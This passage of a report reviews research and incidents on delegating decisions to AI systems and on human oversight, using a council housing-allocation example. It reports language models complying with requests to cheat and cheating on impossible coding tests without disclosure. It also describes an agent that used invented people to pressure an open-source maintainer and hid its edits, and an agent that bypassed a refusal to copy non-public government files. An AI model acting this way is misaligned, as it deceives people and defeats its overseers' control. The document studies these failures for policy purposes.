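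To detect a difference as small as the 3 points between good reasons and no reasons in the laptop study, researchers would need roughly 800 people in each group. Landes and colleagues had about 220. Researchers should also include a human adviser and bring people back weeks later to judge new cases.

People may be persuaded by a reason that is false. In some cases, the system's advice should therefore include the claim that Scheme B reserves the flats with lifts, when under the full rules it does not. The researchers can then count how many people open the rules before they agree.

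## Experiments on delegating tasks and checking answers

Some people would rather not read the rules. Suppose the officer's manager gets a bonus if the average recorded wait falls this year. He probably wouldn't tell an agent to erase the recorded waits of disabled families who refused flats because they couldn't climb the stairs. But he might tell it to lower the average and not ask how. If the agent then adopts the rule from Scheme 1, the manager gets his bonus without having written anything he would be ashamed of.

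*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments testing whether people behave like this manager. They measured how much cheating people asked for and how often human and machine agents complied.

### Reporting a die roll

Most of the experiments used a die-roll task that behavioural scientists have relied on for years. Participants see ten die rolls, report each one, and earn one cent per point reported. Everyone in these experiments saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and a person who reported ten sixes earned 60. The sums are small, but behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

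The first experiment had 597 American participants. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program report for them. The first of these three wrote rules for which number to report for each of the six possible rolls. The second trained the program on one of three sets of example reports, in which the reports were all honest, sometimes too high, or always six. The third set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

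| Method | What counted as honest | Share who were honest | Share expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Every report matches the roll | About 95% | Almost none |
| Writing rules | Every rule matches the roll | About 75% | Almost none |
| Choosing training examples | Picking the honest set | About 50% | 33% |
| Setting a goal | Turning the dial fully to accuracy | About 15% | 14% |

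The figures in the last column are calculated, not experimental findings. Six of the dial's seven positions counted as cheating, including the one next to full accuracy, so someone who turned it without thinking would usually have been classed as a cheat. The fall from 75% to 15% therefore probably overstates the difference between writing rules and setting a goal.

Carelessness can't explain the whole result, however. Between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial turned it all the way to profit, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where some of the researchers work. If these people had chosen at random, only a sixth would have turned it that far. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people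 as honest or dishonest.

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, and they cheated at much the same rates as people who had to delegate. The method of giving instructions did not affect how many people delegated, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the method was vague. People apparently used the cover that a vague instruction gave them, but did not delegate in order to get it.

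### Why a vague instruction makes cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues start from the idea that people pass up money they could get by cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves, or have others see them, as cheats. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie. If they instead turn a dial to "maximize profit", they get the same money but leave the program to produce the lie, and can claim afterwards that they only asked for a good result.

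Participants probably understood the training examples. When the researchers asked a separate group what a program trained on each set would do, the most common answers were correct.

Other results fit the explanation less well. Writing rules requires a person to state the lie in full, yet honesty was about 20 points lower among people who wrote rules than among those who reported in person. Köbis and colleagues hadn't predicted this. People may feel some distance from a false report made by a program, even when their instruction is explicit, or they may find it easier to write a dishonest rule once than to lie ten times. Participants' answers to questions about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment showed no clear pattern. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the method of instruction matters than of why it matters.

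Participants might also have thought they were allowed to use a dial marked "profit", since the researchers had provided it and nobody else lost money. The manager has less excuse, because his profit harms families on the waiting list. But he never meets them, and the agent's summary may show only that the average wait has fallen.

Giving an agent only a target for waiting times is much like setting the dial. Under anticipatory oversight, the manager would also have to write down how the agent should treat refusals, which puts him closer to the position of the people who wrote rules. A quarter of those people still cheated, so this requirement wouldn't stop a determined manager, but it would give auditors a written instruction to check.

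The manager could also get what he wants by choosing a dishonest agent, without giving any instruction. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and chose completely dishonest ones more often when the agents were machines. A council that picked software solely by how far it had cut waiting times elsewhere could choose a dishonest system without realising it.

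### Agents that do as they are told

People mostly instruct language models in ordinary sentences, as they would a colleague. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, one set for a human agent and one for a machine. The writers said about a quarter of these instructions were requests for some cheating, roughly the same proportion as among people who wrote rules. Independent readers put the share at 40%.

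Instructions in ordinary language can contain hints. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The people who read the instructions may have counted hints like this as requests to cheat when the participants who wrote them did not.

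The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the agents responded differently. A further 975 people acted as human agents and could earn money by following the instructions they received. According to the Max Planck Institute, 42% of human agents complied with instructions to cheat as much as possible, compared with 93% for GPT-4. The difference remained when the researchers gave each type of agent the instructions meant for the other, so wording doesn't explain it.

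They then gave 55 requests for maximum cheating to four models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. GPT-4's figure is higher here because this test used only instructions written for machines and ran each one four times.

These results matter even if people ask machines for nothing worse than they would ask of a person. If ten people ask for maximum cheating, about four will get it from human agents and about nine from GPT-4. Machines also make delegation cheaper, so more people will delegate. However, Köbis and colleagues point out that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than a quiet word with a colleague.

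Staff who refuse improper orders protect the public, even if nobody planned it. If the manager told the officer to reset the waits of families who can't climb stairs, she might refuse or ask him to put the order in writing. But she might comply more readily than the human agents did, since she would risk her job and they risked only a small payment.

### Warnings that worked and warnings that didn't

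Köbis and colleagues tried three warnings on the four models. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, and the second was a specific one that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The third was an outright ban, "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each warning either in the developer's standing instructions to the model or at the end of the message from the person delegating the task.

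GPT-4 stopped cheating in most cases with any of the six combinations. The three newer models still cheated in most cases with five of the six. Only the ban at the end of the person's own message made all four models mostly honest. The researchers don't know why GPT-4 was easier to correct, but they suspect that developers had trained the newer models more heavily to please users.

This result is awkward for the council because the warning that worked names the specific wrongdoing, so somebody has to anticipate it. The warning also goes in the manager's message, and the manager is the person least likely to add it, though software could append it automatically, as the researchers did. A standing instruction to treat applicants fairly resembles the general warning, and the three newer models still cheated in most cases when given that one.

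### Keeping money from a charity

Misreporting a die roll has no obvious victim, so Köbis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned a dollar could declare it all and keep 65 cents, or declare nothing and keep the whole dollar.

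This time, people intended machine agents to declare slightly less of their income than human agents, on average 82.9% compared with 85.0%. Independent readers saw no difference between the instructions written for machines and those written for humans. The gap of about two percentage points is small, but it could add up to a lot of money across a country's tax system.

Machines again complied more often with requests to cheat fully. The working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues shows what agents did when the instructions asked them to declare nothing:

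| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

Human and machine agents were completely honest equally often. But many of the people who went along with a dishonest request did so only partly, while the machine nearly always declared everything or nothing. If agents who declared part of the income declared half of it on average, human agents would have declared about 55% of the money overall and the machine about 37%. This partial compliance is why the charity got more from human agents.

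Warnings worked somewhat better in the tax game. Every combination of warning and placement reduced cheating, except the specific warning in the standing instructions. Each of the three warnings made every model except Llama mostly honest when it came at the end of the person's message. The ban was again the most effective.

After the die-roll and tax experiments, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues suggest that software should always let people do a task themselves, and perhaps make that the default. That would be easy to arrange for ten die rolls or 25 lettings, but it would help less where people delegate because they can't keep up with the work.

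### Newer models

The four models in these experiments came out in 2023 and 2024. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested five newer ones on impossible coding tasks. Each task included a test that contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass it only by cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 83 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 78.

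These tasks are closer to the manager's instruction, which sets a target and leaves the method open. Nobody asked the models to cheat, so the figures don't show how they would respond to a request to misreport a die roll. On tasks like these, some models from 2026 still cheat most of the time, and which model the council buys matters more than how recent it is.

Asking a model what it would do may not help the council choose. In an earlier part of the same research, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the dishonest shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, yet it later cheated in 86% of the coding attempts. The council would need to give a model real files and a tempting target, then look at which families got flats.

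The models clearly explained the contradiction to the user in only 72 of 264 cheating attempts. In the other 192, the user would have had to check the work to find the problem.

### Following planted mistakes

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how well people check an AI system's answers. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered 9,593 questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which an obvious answer is wrong. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five, because if it cost ten, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

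Most questions came with a GPT-4o chat assistant. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the obvious wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way. Participants could ignore, question or overrule the assistant.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 46% of the questions right. Another 238 had the assistant and consulted it on a little over half of the questions. They got 71% right when it had the correct answer and 31% when it had the wrong one. Having the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

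The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds for each question. In the third, some people earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows how often people adopted the assistant's answer after consulting it.

| Experiment | Condition | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
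| 1 | No time limit or reward | 93% | 80% |
| 2 | No time limit | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per question | 67% | 72% |
| 3 | No reward or feedback | 88% | 80% |
| 3 | Reward and feedback | 92% | 58% |

Financial reward and feedback together raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. People also became slightly more willing to follow correct answers, so they had become better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more suspicious. They still adopted more than half of the wrong answers. Because the same people got both the reward and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

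Time pressure didn't clearly change how often people followed the assistant, but it made them less likely to correct its mistakes. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer from it ended up with the right one about 20% of the time. Under time pressure, this fell to about 6%. Part of the fall may come from people who ran out of time, because the researchers counted a missing answer as wrong.

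Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI system's answer uncritically. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the result, as with a calculator. People surrendered more often if they trusted AI more, and less often if they did better on a short intelligence test or enjoyed thinking hard.

The share of wrong answers that people followed probably overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given those answers anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 31% is a better measure of that influence. The experiments also didn't observe anyone's thinking, so we can't tell which participants surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense, by following a wrong answer without reading the explanation, and which read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

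### Automation bias

Long before language models, researchers used the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of one's own checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The officer would make the first kind of error if she signed Scheme 1 because it came top, and the second if she never counted the disabled applicants because no warning appeared on the screen.

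Shaw and Nave think cognitive surrender goes further, because a person who surrenders stops deliberating and may come to regard the machine's reasoning as their own. Their experiments mainly measured errors of commission, so the results don't show that a new term is necessary. The council can also learn little from them about errors of omission, which may be harder to prevent because the officer has no recommendation to question.

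### When following the system makes sense

Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is not inherently irrational. If a system is right more often than the person, deferring to it may be the best policy, especially when the work involves probabilities or large amounts of data.

Their own figures support them. In the first experiment, people got 71% of questions right when the assistant was right and 31% when it was wrong. If people kept using it in the same way, they would average about 51% with an assistant that was wrong half the time, compared with 46% alone. It would improve their average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. An unreliable assistant can help because its wrong answers mostly mislead people who would have struggled anyway.

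Average performance is a poor standard for lettings, though it is reasonable for puzzles, where one mistake is as serious as another. If a system handled 24 families better than the officer would but sent a wheelchair user to a third-floor flat without a lift, the average might improve, but the council would still have made a serious and probably unlawful mistake. The officer also needs evidence that the system is better than she is, which is hard to get for moral judgements.

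### Giving up "I don't know"

People who defer may also stop admitting that they are unsure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave participants questions that they could decline to answer. In the first two studies, 36% and 44% of answers from people without AI were "I don't know". People who could ask an AI system for advice almost never gave this answer. Paying people for accuracy didn't restore their willingness to give it.

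The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that with AI advice, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in Bend It Like Beckham. The researchers chose them because AI models usually get such details wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show how AI advice affects accuracy in general. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying, because people who admit they are unsure may check the answer by watching the film.

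An officer who admits she can't tell whether a flat suits a disabled applicant may phone an occupational therapist, but she may never do so if the system always gives her an answer.

### Trusting the system too little

Other experiments have found the opposite mistake, with people relying too little on advice. In an online experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people checking facts gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own accuracy rather than because they underestimated the AI's. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study with a similar result. Advice improved people's performance, but by less than it could have, partly because they accepted that an adviser knew more in general but doubted that this applied to the case in front of them.

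Differences between the tasks may explain why these findings seem to conflict with those on surrender. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave a definite answer with an explanation, but only to people who chose to ask for it. A fact-checker who sees a prediction may already have a view of their own. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The same reviewer can therefore barely look at cases where the system seems confident and overrule it too often in the rest.

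This would help explain why, in the pooled experiments, people working with AI made worse decisions on average than the better of the two alone. It also means that telling reviewers to trust the system less could make their decisions worse.

### Dividing up the cases

Agarwal and colleagues used their experiment to work out which cases people should handle. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's full prediction. People then spend their effort where it is most likely to change the result.

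Sorting cases by the system's confidence works for fact-checking because researchers can measure how often confident predictions are right. The council could use it to check whether applications are complete. It would be risky for choosing who gets a flat, since a system may be confident about Scheme 1 because it has left out the reason against it. The council should also sort those cases by how much harm a mistake would do and whether it could undo the mistake.

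Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In the experiment, people given a reward and feedback followed 58% of wrong answers. If two reviewers each did so independently, both would follow about a third of the wrong answers. But two officers who read the same persuasive summary of Scheme 1 will probably overlook the same rule. The second reviewer would add more by starting from the families' files, without seeing the summary or the first reviewer's decision.

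### From puzzles to moral choices

Shaw and Nave name moral judgement among the subjects that later experiments should test. Their results apply most directly to the factual parts of a moral choice. Counting the disabled applicants Scheme 1 houses is much like solving a puzzle, because there is one right answer and a careful person can find it. People can check the price of the ball in a few seconds, but participants still adopted most of the wrong answers they received. There is little reason to expect a busy officer to check a count more reliably just because she can.

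It is less clear what would happen when she judges whether the scheme is fair. She might be more likely to resist a wrong answer, because people have convictions about fairness that they don't have about the bat-and-ball problem, and participants in the laptop experiment turned against a recommendation when its reasons were absurd. But a moral mistake may be harder to recognise, because there is no calculation to check. Where reasonable people disagree, researchers must decide which answers are wrong before they can count how often someone follows one.

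The die-roll results have a similar limit. Participants know that reporting a six after rolling a one is false, so these experiments are good evidence about a manager who knows what would be wrong and stands to gain from it, but weaker evidence about an officer who gives a vague instruction because she doesn't know what fairness requires.

The officer may also lack feedback, which was part of the only change that clearly helped people reject wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Feedback like that depends on somebody knowing the right answer at once. The officer may not find out that she has made a bad allocation until a family complains, and if the family doesn't complain, she may never find out. If she has no time to check and no way to learn from her mistakes, her review mainly makes her a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for the system's errors.

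The council could give her some feedback by slipping schemes with deliberate mistakes into her list, such as one that gives a wheelchair user an upstairs flat, and telling her straight after her review which ones she missed. It would have to remove the altered schemes before any letters went out. If she caught eight of 20 over a few months, the council would know that her signature was a weak safeguard, and the feedback would have shown her what to look for.

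This would be a harder test than the puzzles in one respect, because the assistant in those experiments was wrong about half the time. If a real system is wrong in one case out of 50, the officer may get used to approving its work, so the council should plant errors rarely enough that she doesn't expect them. But as with automatic checks, the council can plant only the kinds of mistake that somebody has already thought of.

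## Records of real use and reported incidents

Researchers who want to know how people treat a system's advice in ordinary use, where nobody plants mistakes to see whether people catch them, have to search records of what people asked and how they responded. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds such records for a very large number of users. In 2026 it published research on how often people hand moral judgements to Claude and how closely they supervise it when it works as an agent.

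### Asking for a verdict

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could harm the user's judgement: by leading them to believe something false, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values.

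The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values were, so they mostly measured whether a conversation could lead to such harm, not whether it did. For value judgements, they rated the risk as moderate if the user regularly treated Claude as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they were a good person, and as severe if the user systematically left moral judgement to Claude. For actions, they rated it as moderate if the user regularly handed over significant decisions, and as severe if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

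One Claude model discarded conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work, and a more capable one rated the rest. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

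About 700 of the 1.5 million conversations therefore carried a severe risk to value judgements, and about 7,000 a moderate one. These shares are small, but Sharma and colleagues point out that chatbots are used on a huge scale. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 that carried a severe risk.

Risk also varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind. The figure was less than 1% for conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

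Users at risk of handing over value judgements to Claude nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely argued with the answer. The verdict was most often about someone else in their lives. Claude called partners "toxic" or "manipulative", and sometimes told the user to leave. It had heard only the user's side, whereas a friend might also have met the partner.

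In other conversations, Claude wrote complete messages to partners and relatives, sometimes with instructions on when to send them. Some users later said they regretted sending one, with typical complaints such as "It wasn't me."

The figures are a poor measure of deference. Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from what they measured, because a person can defer to someone and still act on their own values. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" may also weigh the answer carefully after closing the chat. The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, and none that anyone had adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. But they could detect either only if the user said so in the same conversation. They would have missed people whose values had shifted without their noticing, as may have happened in the two-week experiments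 with moral chatbots.

User ratings won't expose the problem either. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. The ratings fell below average only where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. This matters because developers train models partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers to test a model that Anthropic uses to predict those preferences. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common harmful answers were.

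The risks also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or they may have had fewer simple errors to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

### A company studying its own product

Because the conversations are private, nobody outside Anthropic could have done this study without its help. Outsiders therefore depend on Anthropic's account of what the conversations contain, and much of that account comes from Claude, which rated the transcripts and summarized what users did. If Claude tends to overlook overconfident answers, it may also overlook them when it grades another Claude model.

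The researchers compared the ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, even though "moderate" is ten times as common as "severe" for value judgements in the table above. Ratings chosen at random would be within one level about 63% of the time if all four levels were equally common.

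Small errors matter more when events are rare. If the rater wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe risk to value judgements, that alone would produce about 750 cases, slightly more than the study found. The study could also have missed cases, since the first filter lost roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates, and this caution applies especially to the severe figures.

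Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the results. Its summary stresses that users give up their judgement voluntarily, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting". The records support this, but a company can change how its product responds to "am I wrong?" much more easily than it can change how its customers behave. To its credit, Anthropic published unflattering findings, and the researchers released their rating instructions so that other companies could repeat the work. *Who's in Charge?* is listed by ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

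Outside researchers have since gained some access. In a pilot, Anthropic ran studies for Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic paid for the runs, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the set-up. This lets outside researchers choose the questions, though Anthropic still controls the data.

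### Approving what an agent does

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before each action, which made its use a large natural test of step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

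The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they were still overseeing the agent but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but some of the rise is simply because people who approve every step can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that at least some were paying attention but doesn't show what they missed.

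A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), adds that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless. To judge how careful users are, we would need to know how often they approve harmful requests.

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Programmers might take more care with their own files, or less care after months of harmless requests.

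Anthropic was arguing for a new feature that has software check the agent's actions and removes most requests for permission, so it had a reason to publish figures that make human review look bad. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the announcement, accepts that people tire of approving requests, but asks for more independent confirmation of the company's claims that the feature resists attacks.

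Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Part of the difference must come from the plans themselves, since a plan can be wrong in more ways than a command, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a change. But a plan is also easier to judge, because it shows what the agent is trying to do. The housing officer would therefore probably do better to spend an hour on the rules of Scheme 1 than to approve 25 offer letters one by one. Under Baum and colleagues' anticipatory oversight, she would also spend that time on the rules.

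Records are less detailed for agents other than Claude Code. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared impossible to undo. Claude also made these judgements, looking at each action without the surrounding work. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. A council's offer letter would also count, so the low average is a poor guide to how often lettings work would involve irreversible actions.

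### What people say they would hand over

When surveyed, people set firmer limits on the use of AI. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults what role AI should play in various activities. About three quarters thought it should have some role in forecasting the weather. About as many thought it should have no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two thirds thought it should have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love.

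Yet some of Claude's users asked it "does he love me", and they were most likely to hand over their judgement on relationships. This may still be consistent with Pew's findings, because a third of its respondents did not rule out AI matchmaking, and chatbot users may come disproportionately from that third. Pew also asked about AI's place in society, and a person can think something unwise in general but still do it after an argument.

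The die-roll experiments came closer to comparing what people say with what they do. Most participants in the later experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future, although many people in an earlier one had chosen to delegate it. These were different people using different software, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Broader survey questions are even less informative. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), a survey in August 2026 found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. Someone who sees AI as a risk might still let an agent book a dentist's appointment. A council that wants to know which decisions its staff hand over to AI should look at its logs, because a questionnaire would mostly measure what staff think they ought to do.

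### What one incident can show

An incident shows that a failure is possible under the conditions in which it happened. This refutes any claim that the failure could never happen because, for instance, a judge reads every order before signing it.

A reported incident can't show how common the failure is, because that would require counting the times people used a system in the same way without trouble, and nobody reports those. Incidents also become public only when somebody notices them and thinks they are worth reporting.

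The four cases below differ in how much authority people gave the system, from helping with a draft to using the internet freely. In each case, it matters what the system produced, who could have stopped it, and who answered for the result.

### Two withdrawn court orders

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against a drug company, with quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education. His order named parties who weren't in the case and misquoted the law. After Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges about AI, they explained what had happened in letters that he published in October 2025.

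Neither judge had authorized an AI system to decide anything. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. The judges had delegated the drafting to their staff, as judges usually do, and the staff had then delegated part of it to AI tools.

Either judge could have caught the errors by having someone compare the draft with its sources, but both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Lawyers in the two cases noticed the problems. Courts have this advantage over most public bodies because each side pays someone to look for mistakes in the judge's writing, while a family on a housing list, for example, rarely has anyone to check the decisions made about it.

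The judges themselves took responsibility for the errors, withdrew the orders and described new checks. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law, so the false details may not have changed his decision, but they did affect what he told the parties. A court owes the losing side reasons as well as a result, and reasons that rest on an invented quotation do not explain that result.

### Albania's AI minister

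In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual minister called Diella and said it would take over decisions on public tenders and free them of corruption. Until then, Diella had been an assistant on a government website, where it helped people obtain official documents.

Diella had less formal authority than its title suggested. A presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, and opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. At the launch, the government did not explain who would check Diella's decisions or how it would prevent people from manipulating them. Bidders therefore could not tell whether the system would gather documents, recommend a winner or choose one, which are very different levels of authority.

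In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors had the director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest in an investigation into the alleged rigging of tenders. The allegations expose a weakness in Rama's argument, though they don't show that Diella produced a corrupt decision. Officials still write the criteria, supply the data and choose the contractor that maintains the software, so replacing the official who scores the bids moves the opportunity for corruption to these earlier steps.

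Rama would have to answer for a bad award. But he would probably know little about any particular tender, and the engineers who understood the system would not expect to answer for it. Tracing would then fail, as it did in the autonomous weapon example.

### Agents that put pressure on a stranger

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published its *Incident Report* in August 2026. The report describes an exercise in which AISI gave seven models, acting as agents, a cyber security challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. AISI left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off some of the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, and says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

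In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public open-source project. It then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When somebody questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

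AISI had not expected the agents to direct their efforts at real people, so it had not anticipated that one would invent supporters to win an approval. If the agent had only been able to propose this, someone at AISI would surely have refused. Because the agent could act without asking, a stranger had to refuse instead.

The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm in the outside world, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

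The maintainer did far better than the testers who approved dangerous commands. One likely reason is that people are suspicious of proposals from strangers but not of requests their own agent makes in the middle of a job. Relying on such suspicion would still be unwise. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in the exercise, and AISI could not have known how carefully the maintainer would read the proposal.

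AISI took much of the responsibility. It admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that nobody had built a way to monitor the runs as they happened. It notified the people its agents had contacted and said it planned an outside review by METR. However, Scientific American reports that AISI declined its requests for interviews.

In Baum and colleagues' terms, the missing instruction was a failure of specification, for which AISI would be responsible. A rule against contacting anyone outside the exercise would have covered fake identities even if AISI had not foreseen them, and network limits, which AISI is now building, could have enforced it. But a person given the same task would have known without a rule not to deceive a stranger, so the models' developers also bear some responsibility.

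In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also gave the agent a reason to look for an unusual approach, because it made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the permitted limits. Several recent models similarly cheated on coding tasks when they could not pass honestly. The mistake can't explain every case, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI also can't be certain when an agent understood that the people were real.

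Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), but these rates are a poor guide to behaviour outside the exercise. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. The conditions were also unlike those in which most people use these models, since the agents had open internet access, fewer filters and a task that sometimes looked impossible. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

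### The Medicare files

An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website during the company's training and evaluation work. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in Victoria.

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the agent asked for certain data and was refused. It then got into an old statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and copied health statistics and internal files that were not public. The statistics were totals, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

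The refusal was about as clear a reason to stop as an agent could meet. The agent failed to track that reason, because it changed only its method and kept pursuing its target. Nobody had told it to ignore refusals, but its training had not given them enough weight against the target.

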